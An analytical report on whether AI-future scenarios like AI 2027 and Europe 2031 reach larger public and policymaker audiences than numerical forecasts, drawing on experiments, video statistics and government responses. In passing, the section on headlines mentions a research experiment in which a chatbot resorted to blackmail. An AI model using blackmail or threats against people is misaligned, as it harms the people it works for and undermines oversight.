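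Writers also cite works as examples of a view. The same passage of the Safety Report mentions that "some have hypothesised" that fully automated research could greatly accelerate AI progress, which is the central idea of AI 2027. A citation after a sentence like that shows that somebody holds the view, but doesn't imply agreement with it. Famous stories probably get many citations of this kind because they are convenient for introducing a debate.

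Other citations reject the work they cite. In their supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland use Epoch's detailed description of the steps in AI research but disagree with GATE, Epoch's model of how AI could affect the economy. By default, GATE assumes that AI software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this limit "far too low" and point to an earlier model with a limit of a trillion. The limit matters because it determines how far AI could improve while running on existing chips. An index that recorded both references would add one citation to each Epoch work, although the supplement uses one and rejects the other.

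Some medical guidelines list the studies that their writers considered but excluded, and an automatic citation count can include those studies. The Centre for Future Generations cites AI 2027 to acknowledge informal contact with the team behind it, which is neither agreement nor disagreement.

To separate these purposes, someone has to read the sentences around each citation. Two people could classify a random sample of 100 citations for each work in the matched set and compare their answers. Suppose AI 2027 had 400 citations, 20% of which used it as evidence, and the survey had 300, 70% of which did. The survey would be cited as evidence 210 times and AI 2027 80 times, even though AI 2027 had more citations in total.

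## Whether the story form causes the larger audience

AI 2027 had about five times as many users in 2025 as Epoch AI's entire website. It is a story, but it differs from most forecasts in other ways too. One of its endings is human extinction. Scott Alexander already had a large readership, and Kokotajlo was known as a former OpenAI employee who had criticised the company. The AI Futures Project lists a New York Times article and two podcasts among the early coverage. The story also had a professionally designed website and came out in a year when interest in AI was growing fast. Any of these could also have drawn readers to a forecast.

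A work can become famous without the story form. METR's chart has no plot, and Matt Shumer's essay has no sequence of dated events. The form also doesn't guarantee a large audience, since one Chinese retelling of AI 2027 had 24 views. It is still unclear how much the form adds to a work's audience on average.

### Stories and statistics in memory

*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports controlled experiments on how long different kinds of information affect beliefs. In the main experiment, 984 people each considered three products. They saw a statistic summarising many reviews for one product, a story about a single review for another, and nothing for the third. They stated their beliefs straight away and again a day later.

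The statistics moved beliefs more at first, but over the day their average effect shrank by 73%, while that of the stories shrank by only 32%. If a statistic initially moves someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12, then a day later the statistic's effect is 5.4 points (20 × 0.27) and the story's is 8.2 (12 × 0.68). At these rates, a story that starts with 40% of the statistic's effect has the same effect after a day.

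This could help a story's audience grow, because people can only recommend what they remember. But the researchers chose what each participant saw, so the experiment doesn't show which format people would have picked. The stories were also short accounts of one review, whereas AI 2027 is 71 pages and contains many numbers.

A newer experiment suggests that the emotional direction of a story matters more than the fact that it is a story. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. Participants saw an analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short description that supported it, and then learned whether the information was about the right company. When it was about a different one, they should have ignored it, but the bare verdict still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and the verdict with a story moved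 them by 4.2. In a further experiment with more neutral descriptions, the stories' extra effect disappeared.

Stories had a somewhat larger effect on video than in text (5.2 points against 3.3), but so did bare verdicts, and the story's extra effect over a bare verdict didn't differ to a statistically significant degree between the two. The result is a reason to doubt that a label such as Citrini's "a scenario, not a prediction" fully protects readers from treating a story as a forecast. But it concerns the effect on people who have already read something, and is little evidence of how many people will read it.

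### Negative words in headlines

The best experimental evidence on what people choose to open comes from Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million displays.

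On average, people clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would take the average from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Five negative words would raise it by 12%. If the effect kept compounding, a fivefold increase would take 71 negative words, nearly five times the length of the headline.

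The number of negative words in a headline therefore can't explain much of a fivefold gap. The choice of headline as a whole can matter far more. Robertson and colleagues cite a story, apparently about sexual assault in the military, that was tested with different headlines. A headline describing a rape at work and a boss trying to silence the victim had a click-through rate of 0.92%. One with an appeal to people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes had a rate of 0.21%.

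A YouTuber's anecdote suggests that changing a title can greatly increase a video's audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Drew Spartz, who runs the AI Species channel, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Both words are negative, so a count of negative words would show no change. This is Spartz's own account of a single video, which might have gained viewers without the new title.

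The Upworthy tests don't cover long documents. A click takes a second, and nobody recorded whether visitors read to the end. The tests also compared headlines for the same story, so they can't show whether a frightening 71-page scenario gets more readers than a reassuring one. But YouTube promotes videos that people click on, so a 12% higher click rate there could eventually produce a much larger difference in views.

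### Experiments with AI material

Several recent studies have given people texts about AI and measured their views, but none seems to have compared a scenario with a forecast that contained the same predictions.

Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. This is some evidence against the idea that stories about extinction draw more readers because extinction is the most frightening subject. Many people may worry more about losing their jobs, and Citrini's memo was about jobs.

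Dates alone seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which American adults read that major AI breakthroughs were either close or a long way off. Those told the breakthroughs were close predicted somewhat earlier automation, but they weren't significantly more alarmed than the others, and their policy preferences hardly changed. A bare forecast that human-level AI is a few years away may therefore fail to worry people.

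*The As-If Machine* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a story would have succeeded where the dates failed. In its experiments, people worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. The system supplied the structure and physical details, and participants supplied the feelings and the first-person view. The exercise made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Feeling closer to the risk was associated with a difference in attitudes about one and a half times as large for satellite policy as for science funding, perhaps because people had firmer views on funding. Neither topic was AI risk, and unlike the exercise, AI 2027 doesn't put its readers into the plot.

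Stories can also make people think of more kinds of harm. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), one group read stories, another read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types and measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are distributed more evenly:

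H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in type i, and 2 to the power H is the number of equally common types that would give the same H. The control group's score of 2.33 corresponds to about 5 types, the story readers' 2.93 to about 8, and the discussion group's 3.70 to 13. Discussion therefore added more than the stories did.

Plain argument may change minds too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey had no control group, and people who already put the risk at about 50% on average aren't typical of the public.

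These studies all measure persuasion among people who agreed to take part. A work could persuade everyone who finishes it and still have few readers, so even a large effect on belief wouldn't explain AI 2027's traffic.

### Two videos from one channel

Comparing works from the same publisher removes some of the differences between AI 2027 and an ordinary forecast. The best example is 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its second long video, released on October 2, 2025, was about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, published figures for both:

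| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |

The AI 2027 video had 3.3 times as many views as the Grok video, but it had been out for about three months longer. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 5.1 million views for the AI 2027 video in September, when it was at most about 12 weeks old. The Grok video had 2.7 million at almost 12 weeks. At a similar age, the AI 2027 video had about 1.9 times as many views, or somewhat more if the September count was from early in the month.

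Production quality can't explain that lead. The channel used the same presenter for both videos and, according to *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, the same director. It spent slightly more on the second video.

The newsletter that 80,000 Hours sent to 500,000 people directly explains little of the gap in views between the two videos. About 356,000 of the first video's views came from outside YouTube, compared with 30,000 of the second's. Even if all of those views came from the newsletter, the difference would account for only 5% of the gap. Early views from the newsletter may also have led YouTube to show the first video to more people. But Messinger says that the click rate rose over time, so the people YouTube showed it to later were more likely to click than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter.

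People clicked on the Grok video more often than the AI 2027 video when YouTube showed it to them, and they watched a larger share of it. A gripping story should improve both measures, but the AI 2027 video got more views because YouTube showed it to far more people. Messinger guesses that it was easier to share, had a more emotional ending, and was fresher because it was a new channel's first big release. Some of the difference is probably also luck, since when a channel's first big video does far better than its makers expected, the next one is likely to do worse.

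A more basic limitation of the comparison is that both videos are stories, one about an imagined future and the other about something that happened. Comparing them can suggest that AI 2027 was an unusually good subject, but it can't show how a 35-minute video about survey results would have done. The channel's third film, described in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), adapts a fictional scenario from a book about AI and extinction. Its views at 12 weeks would help show whether scenarios do well in general or only AI 2027 did, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of all three videos at the same age.

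Other channels also did well with AI 2027. Messinger reports that a video by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan was 8.1 times as successful as her average, and that the BBC World Service's version was an outlier for the BBC. These cases are useful because they involve different presenters and audiences. However, Messinger was listing reasons for a success, and a fair test would include AI 2027 videos that did poorly, such as the Bilibili walkthrough with 105 views. All the makers could also draw on the story's fame, and an equally famous forecast might have given them a similar boost.

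Titles and thumbnails (the small pictures that people click on) also make the comparison harder. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, mostly after release, and runs each test for about six hours. Its staff find it hard to predict which will win, but they have learned that graphs work surprisingly well, which may help forecasters a little.

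### AI 2040 and the same authors' forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published both scenarios and numerical forecasts, so comparing its own works holds the authors' fame roughly constant. The most useful comparison would be between its scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) and the forecasting model it released in December 2025.

In AI 2040, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a "positive vision" and mainly a recommendation, though they do predict that the plan would have the effects they describe. It has the same authors and form as AI 2027 but a much happier ending. If it had drawn a similar audience, fear would look less important to AI 2027's success, and if it had drawn a tenth as many people, the story form would look like a weaker explanation.

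There appear to be no published visitor figures for AI 2040 or the forecasting model. The AI Futures Project announced both in its Substack newsletter, which has over 29,000 subscribers. The scenario's announcement got only slightly more likes than the model's, but it got 41 restacks (shares with other Substack users), compared with 17 for the model's and 15 for an April 2026 update to the group's forecasts.

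This is weak evidence that the scenario was easier to share, because the numbers are tiny and the likes and restacks were for the announcement, not the work. A subscriber might have liked the news that AI 2040 was finished without reading any of it.

AI 2040 had plenty of help from well-known people. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, promoted it in *Introducing Plan A*, and Rodriguez and Cox announced an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about it. Lawfare, which covers law and national security and had also covered AI 2027, interviewed Kokotajlo about it. If traffic figures are published and prove low, a lack of famous supporters won't be a good explanation.

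A low figure for AI 2040 could have causes other than its happier ending. AI 2040 is a sequel and comes with more than a dozen supplements. It also recommends reading on a normal computer, which may have put off people who opened the link on a phone.

### Promotion and timing

Paying someone who already has an audience can greatly increase views. ControlAI, a British campaign group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber had 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make content about AI safety, and its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month.

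Such funding probably helps alarming works more than expert surveys, because the groups that pay want people to worry about AI. But it doesn't have to favour stories over other formats. A campaign group could pay the same YouTuber to explain a chart, and some of the sponsored videos cover how quickly AI is improving.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignation posts that show the effect of timing most clearly, though none is a scenario. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon posted a similar warning when he left Anthropic in September 2026, and it passed 100 million views within days.

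Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public was ready by September. American opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March, and politicians of both parties were already responding. This fits Coxon's success, but Leike got about six times as many views as Sharma without any such backlash to build on, while Sharma posted just as opinion was turning. Leike was more senior, and Sharma's count covers only two days, but the public's mood can't be the whole explanation.

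Lichtenberg also discusses information cascades, in which people copy what others appear to believe instead of relying on their own judgement. A post that gets early attention for some trivial reason can spread much further than an equally good one. Several senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon's warning, and their support could have started such a cascade. The same process could give one AI scenario a far larger audience than a similar one.

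### How much each explanation can carry

The available comparisons give very different ratios:

| Explanation | Comparison | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An imagined future instead of a real event | 80,000 Hours' two videos at a similar age | about 1.9 |
| AI 2027 as a subject | Yoganathan's video against her channel's average | 8.1 |
| Negative wording | One more negative word in a headline | 1.02 |
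| Paid access to an audience | ControlAI's collaboration against all its own videos | 200 |
| Timing, author and luck | Coxon's post against Leike's | at least 16 |

These differences overlap, and most come from cases that people reported because they were striking, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. But they show that promotion, timing and luck can each produce a difference larger than AI 2027's fivefold lead over Epoch, so that lead alone is not good evidence that the story form draws a larger audience.

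A reasonable guess is that telling a forecast as a story roughly doubles its audience in a typical case and increases it much more in a few lucky ones. The 1.9 from the two videos is only loosely relevant, since it doesn't compare a story with a forecast. The effect could be close to zero for readers who need a number for their work.

Production quality probably explains little of the difference in audience between expensive videos, but it may explain a lot of the difference between a well-designed website and a PDF. The authors' fame must have helped AI 2027 at the start, but it can't explain why their forecasts seem much less famous, if they are.

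Some of these explanations partly depend on the story form. YouTubers adapted AI 2027 partly because it already had characters, a plot and an ending. Their videos count as promotion, but there might have been fewer of them without the story. If so, someone who subtracts the effect of all promotion would underestimate the effect of the story form.

### A test that would separate them

A good experiment would turn one set of predictions into eight documents with the same length, design and publication date. Each document would be a story or a forecast report, stress the dangers or the benefits, and carry a famous or an unknown author's name, with one document for every combination. Famous authors would have to agree to the use of their names and stand behind the text.

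The researchers would then show people browsing a news site or social network links to randomly chosen versions. They would record who clicked, how long they read and whether they shared the link. A month later, they would ask a sample of these people what they believed. Comparing all the stories with all the reports would isolate the effect of form, because both groups would have the same mix of tones and authors.

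The test doesn't need a huge sample. If 1.39% of people click on the reports, as at Upworthy, and the true rate for stories is 20% higher, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0139 and p₂ = 0.0167, this gives roughly 30,000 displays each for stories and reports. A big newsletter or website could reach that number in a day.

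Parts of this design already exist. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and separately varies two other kinds of information. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives people different briefing packets, including a "Doomsday" one about severe risks, and surveys them before and after. Both measure what people think after receiving the material. Such studies would be much more useful for questions about audience if participants could also choose what to open.

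Even the eight-version test would miss most of viral spread, which depends on people influencing each other. Measuring that would require randomising whole works. A publisher could commission many sets of predictions, randomly assign each to become a story or a report, and track their audiences for a year. If audiences typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction, the publisher would need about 32 works of each kind to detect a fivefold advantage for stories, and more than 170 of each to detect a doubling. There aren't nearly that many well-known AI scenarios.

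## What policymakers read and use

Lawmakers and their advisers are such a small part of any audience that public traffic figures are a poor guide to what they read. AI 2027's website had about 5 million users in 2025. Suppose 2 million of them were American adults, out of roughly 265 million. If members of Congress were as likely as other adults to open the page, about 4 of the 535 would have done so, fewer than a forecaster could reach with one well-attended talk.

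Members who work on technology were probably much more likely than average to see the story, so 4 may be far too low. But a large public audience isn't enough for a work to reach officials. Officials have to be unusually interested in it, or someone has to pass it on to them.

### JD Vance and AI 2027

The most senior known reader of an AI scenario is JD Vance, the US vice president. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, who had already interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for his podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance didn't name the paper in that exchange, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027.

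Vance's remark is good evidence compared with other remarks of this kind, because he made it on the record within two months of publication. He may also have been curious for a personal reason, since the story includes a vice president. But he didn't say how many of the 71 pages he had read. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and moved on.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

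Vice President Vance's answer may encourage people who want a pause, because he didn't dismiss the idea even though Washington has treated most new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. But a race with a Chinese company drives much of AI 2027's plot, and Vance may have finished it more worried about losing the race than about the AI.

His earlier views make it hard to attribute either effect to the story. In February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", so he already saw AI as something countries win or lose. Reading the story may have made him uncertain about a pause, but he might have given the same answer without it.

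Nothing he said later suggests that he changed his mind. NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job* (2025) reported his doubts about mass job losses that August. In a radio interview covered by The Blaze, he said that America was ahead of China in AI, but not by much, and that he didn't want American soldiers to bring muskets to a fight against M-16s.

At least one other person in the White House knew the story. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus describes how Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, reacted angrily when Kokotajlo moved his expected dates back. Krishnan may have relied on the original dates, or he may have disliked their influence on other people.

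Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, argues that the White House is guided by a few podcasts, that those podcasts embraced AI 2027, and that America has built its AI policy around a fantasy. His evidence is that many of the story's talking points resemble Washington's. But AI companies and people worried about China were making similar points before the story was written. Marcus also has a grievance against the podcasts, which he says refused to let him reply.

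He also claimed victory over the dates too soon. The AI Futures Project's expected date has returned to 2027, so an official who dismissed the story because of the delay would have had to reconsider within about a year.

### Europe 2031 and European governments

*Europe 2031* has more political readers on record than *AI 2027*, though most of the reports are vague. In the story, a European Commission official fails to convince her superiors that AI matters. The US government eventually threatens to cut off Europe's access to American computing power unless the US gets control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips.

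According to Pearl, the Guardian reported that the story had reached senior politicians, that members of the European Parliament had read it, and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Pearl doesn't say how many members had read it or who took part in the talks. "Informed" could mean that diplomats discussed the scenario at length or that someone briefly mentioned it.

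One member, Nicolás Casares of Spain, has commented by name. ARY News' *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* quotes him as saying that parts of the story could happen but that its authors were raising the alarm "a bit" to get attention. He seems to have read it the way politicians read most lobbying, as a real concern with some exaggeration.

*Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reception. Schaefer spoke to around a dozen people working on European AI policy and found that the story was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles. Many of those interviewed disliked it. The people who wrote the story want Europe to deregulate data-centre construction and work with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe called spending public money this way misguided, and preferred to build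 on Europe's strengths in chip-making equipment and specialised models. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe said it was unfair to portray Commission officials as out of touch.

The named critics and supporters in Schaefer's article all work for think tanks, campaign groups or similar organisations. These people brief officials, so their attention matters, but it isn't evidence that officials read the story themselves. Daan Juijn, a co-author of the story, told Schaefer that "for many people, we said the quiet part out loud". If he is right, much of the story's success came from people who already agreed with it and could now share it to make their case.

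The story's timing makes its influence even harder to judge. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models to US nationals. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. According to Schaefer, the story had come out only two days earlier, and its authors hadn't expected Europe to lose access to leading models until 2029.

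The real restriction was milder than the one in *Europe 2031*. It ended on June 30, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). But the restriction gave European politicians a reason to worry about dependence on American AI, whether or not they had heard of *Europe 2031*. That leaves only two days of data for measuring the scenario's own effect.

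The strongest evidence that policymakers have read any scenario is a letter the Dutch government sent to parliament on November 6, 2026, responding to the scenario Europe2031 and to the National AI Delta Plan. 1848.nl, a website that collects Dutch parliamentary papers, has a copy titled *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). The government wrote that both works had the same core message, that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their future. It credited the plan with offering a strategy and concrete recommendations, and Europe2031 with showing what could happen if European AI strategy isn't ambitious enough.

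Officials in at least one ministry had to deal with the story and write down what they thought its point was. That is more than anyone has shown for AI 2027. It still doesn't show that they used the story, since governments answer many reports and a thank-you takes little effort. A budget line or a clause in a law that officials could trace to the story would be much better evidence.

The Dutch government was also the most likely to respond, because the company that Europe loses in the story is Dutch. Juijn used to work at the Dutch economics ministry, according to Boekestijn (2026), in *Wat gebeurt er als Europa de snelheid, schaal en impact van AI*. *Europe 2031* comes from a team that includes people who have advised political leaders and co-authored the Dutch and German national AI strategies. It thanks a communications specialist for helping the story reach its intended audiences. An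 equally gripping story by unknown novelists might not have received a letter.

### How forecasters reach governments directly

Organisations that publish numbers often talk to officials in person, and website figures don't count those conversations. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference. It also briefed congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate, and took part in the first meeting of a British government council on AI and energy. If these briefings reached 200 people in total, that would equal 0.02% of the 987,000 users of Epoch's website that year, but those 200 could easily matter more to policy than all the other users.

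Epoch AI also completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. Its clients included the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, along with technology companies and investors. A paid consultation is better evidence of demand than a download, because somebody in government had to approve the spending. But the public record doesn't show whether these two bodies wanted forecasts or something else, such as help counting chips.

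Epoch's evidence for its influence comes partly from testimonials, which it chose from responses to its own survey. Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, said Epoch was "highly trusted by all camps" and that she had heard people in federal policy circles in Washington praise its work. Philip Fox, of the KIRA Center, said a report on Germany's AI computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters and had informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

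These are useful descriptions of how a number gets from a database to an official. But Epoch AI had no reason to publish unenthusiastic answers, and none of the ten people it quotes is a serving official. They work for think tanks, funders, universities, research groups and an AI company, so they mostly know second-hand what officials read.

Scenario writers can brief policymakers directly, just as forecasters do. *Europe 2031* clearly came from people with contacts in government, and Kokotajlo could brief a committee on a scenario as easily as on a probability estimate. Forecasting groups may depend more on briefings because fewer people find their work on their own.

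### What officials say they read

Surveys can cover more officials than interviews and anecdotes do. The best known is Avey and Desch's *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), which had 234 responses from current and former senior US national security officials, about a quarter of those contacted. The officials said they followed academic research on security. They found case studies and work on particular regions more useful than formal mathematical models, and relied heavily on the major newspapers.

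Officials' liking for case studies may not extend to AI scenarios, because case studies describe real events. An official who likes to read about the Cuban missile crisis may have no patience for an invented crisis in 2029. The survey also covered officials from an earlier period and didn't ask them about AI scenarios.

State lawmakers gave a different answer in *State Legislators' Sources and Use of Information* (2015). Dodson, Geary and Brownson interviewed 25 US state legislators who sat on health committees, and most said they wanted data and statistics. Their most trusted sources included advocacy, lobby and industry groups as well as government bodies. The sample was small, and unlike officials working on superintelligence, health committees have statistics on almost everything they discuss.

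Answers like these are suspect because people overstate how much serious material they read. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), Prior compared Americans' survey answers about watching television news with ratings based on measured viewing. The surveys exaggerated the audience by a factor of three on average. Officials have an extra motive to exaggerate, since admitting that they make decisions without reading the evidence would be embarrassing. A politician might also claim to know a fashionable story to seem up to date.

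One remedy is to include a title that doesn't exist. Suppose 30% of officials say they have read AI 2027, and 12% say they have read the invented report. If the people who haven't read AI 2027 are equally likely to make a false claim about it, the true share is:

(0.30 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 20%

The correction is rough, because false claims are probably more common for a famous title than for an unknown one, but it would be far better than using the uncorrected 30%.

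No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked officials which AI scenarios and forecasts they had read. Earlier surveys, such as one that Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues ran with local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, asked what officials thought about AI and its regulation. A survey with a dozen questions about reading, including one about a fake title to detect false claims, would be better evidence than all the anecdotes about Vance.

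### Experiments on policymakers

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets which document. *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers* (2011) comes closest to comparing stories with data. Brownson and colleagues sent briefs about breast cancer screening to 291 legislators, legislative staff and senior executive-branch officials in six US states. Each person received one of four versions at random, centred on either a story or data, with either statewide or local figures.

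Staff found the story with state figures most useful, while legislators preferred the data with state figures. Anyone who thinks politicians need anecdotes and their staff need data might expect the reverse.

This result is weak evidence. With three kinds of participant and four briefs, there were only about 24 people in each combination, and they reported how likely they were to use the brief, not whether they actually used it. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any general claim that "policymakers prefer stories".

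Stories can also backfire with politicians. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, in *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support Among State Legislators*, gave 496 state legislators material about places where it is hard to buy healthy food. A story about one person provoked more counterarguments than the other versions, but adding a map of how common such places are offset this effect. The map added nothing to a story about a whole community. Presumably a legislator can dismiss one unlucky person as an exception, and the map makes that harder. By analogy, it may have been wise to publish AI 2027 with its research supplements.

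The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 municipalities. In one, many local officials gave up lottery tickets to learn the results of policy studies, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued larger studies more, so they weren't just looking for findings they liked.

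In the other experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on studies that had found reminder letters to taxpayers increase tax payments. Learning about this research, without a story attached, made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third.

Emailing research to American legislators has had smaller but detectable effects. In one trial, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), researchers emailed short summaries of evidence on current issues to randomly chosen state legislators, who later posted about research on social media roughly a quarter more often than others did. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley and colleagues, 2021) reports a more intensive trial in Congress, which put researchers in contact with randomly chosen offices. Those offices introduced bills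 that made more use of research, though a bill that mentions evidence may still not pass.

None of these trials involved predictions about AI, and that matters a lot when interpreting the Brazilian result. A reminder letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without anyone's approval, and the studies measured its effects. A mayor or president can't tell what to do from a forecast that superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029. *Europe 2031* and AI 2040 do include recommendations, which may help them with officials more than their characters do.

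Forecasts are also at a disadvantage because people who work on policy pay too little attention to how uncertain a result is, as Vivalt and Coville found in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*. An official who remembers only the middle of Kokotajlo and Lifland's very wide range for superintelligence is no more cautious after reading the forecast than after reading the story.

### Three explanations of the gap

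Officials may read what everyone else reads. Vance fits this explanation, and so does the reliance on newspapers that Avey and Desch found. But if this were the whole explanation, AI 2027's fivefold lead over Epoch's website would carry over to governments, and the published record doesn't show that. It includes one vice president and an adviser for scenarios, and a series of briefings and government clients for forecasts.

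The record of what officials read is also biased towards scenarios, because journalists are more likely to ask about them. Journalists will ask a vice president about a story in which AI kills everyone, but hardly any would ask whether he has seen a projection of data-centre capacity. The list of named readers would therefore look much the same even if officials read ten forecasts for every scenario.

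The idea that intermediaries decide what reaches policymakers explains more of the evidence. Vance hadn't listened to the podcast, but he identified the paper by its author's appearance on it, so the podcast probably helped mark the paper as important. Fox's think tank turned Epoch's data into advice for German officials. Boekestijn, a Dutch commentator and former member of parliament, had Juijn on his podcast and then published a summary. The summary begins with Europe's mistakes and Europe's share of the world's computing power (5%, against 70% for the United States and 15% for China), so people who read only the summary got the argument and the numbers without most of the novella.

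Intermediaries can also explain why works with large public audiences don't always have the most political influence. A work needs a few hundred of the right readers, and a viral video reaches some of them, but inefficiently. If staff like stories and their bosses like data, as Brownson's result suggests, a work with both has a better chance of getting from staff to their bosses. This is speculation from a small trial about breast cancer, but AI 2027 and *Europe 2031* both combine stories with data.

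A more flattering explanation for storytellers is that stories put a subject on the agenda and sober works supply the details. The classic example predates these scenarios. In *Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan describes how President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether it could happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

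The Dutch letter has a similar structure, with the story describing a danger and the Delta Plan proposing what to do. But we remember *WarGames* because something came of it, and we have no record of the alarming films that presidents watched and forgot. Numbers and events can also set the agenda without a story. METR's chart led investors to argue about AI progress, and an order from Washington showed Europe's dependence more clearly in one evening than a 20,000-word story could.

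The agenda-setting explanation is hard to disprove when people apply it after the fact, because almost any AI policy since April 2025 came after some famous story. Parliamentary records would allow a better test. Researchers could count questions about a specific danger in a story, such as losing access to foreign models, for several months before and after publication, then compare the change with the change for AI dangers the story left out. This test won't work for *Europe 2031* because of the Anthropic order, but it might for the next well-known scenario.

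On the evidence so far, the intermediaries explain the most. The other two explanations probably hold in particular cases, such as Vance for one and the Netherlands for the other, but only a few examples support either.

### Thinking tool or prediction

Governments commission scenarios for reasons that have little to do with audience size. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) argues that extending current trends in a straight line fails when politics is unstable, and that policymakers need scenarios to challenge their assumptions and show which choices matter most. A trend line can't represent an American ultimatum over ASML, and an official who has never imagined one is unlikely to have prepared for it.

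The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), for example, developed five scenarios for 2040 in *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, working with 35 experts from EU institutions, national human rights bodies, universities and campaign groups. The group varied how strong the EU is and whether the rest of the world is cooperative or hostile. FRA then decided what future it wanted, looked for policies that might lead there, and tested them against possible disruptions.

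Testing a policy requires several scenarios. A policy that works in four out of five is safer than one that works only in the most likely, and a planner can't see that difference from a single plot. Readers are also unlikely to mistake five incompatible stories for a prediction. AI 2027 and Europe 2031 each follow one main plot, which makes them more enjoyable to read but less useful for planning. An official could get some of the benefit by reading both along with AI 2040, but the three weren't designed as a set.

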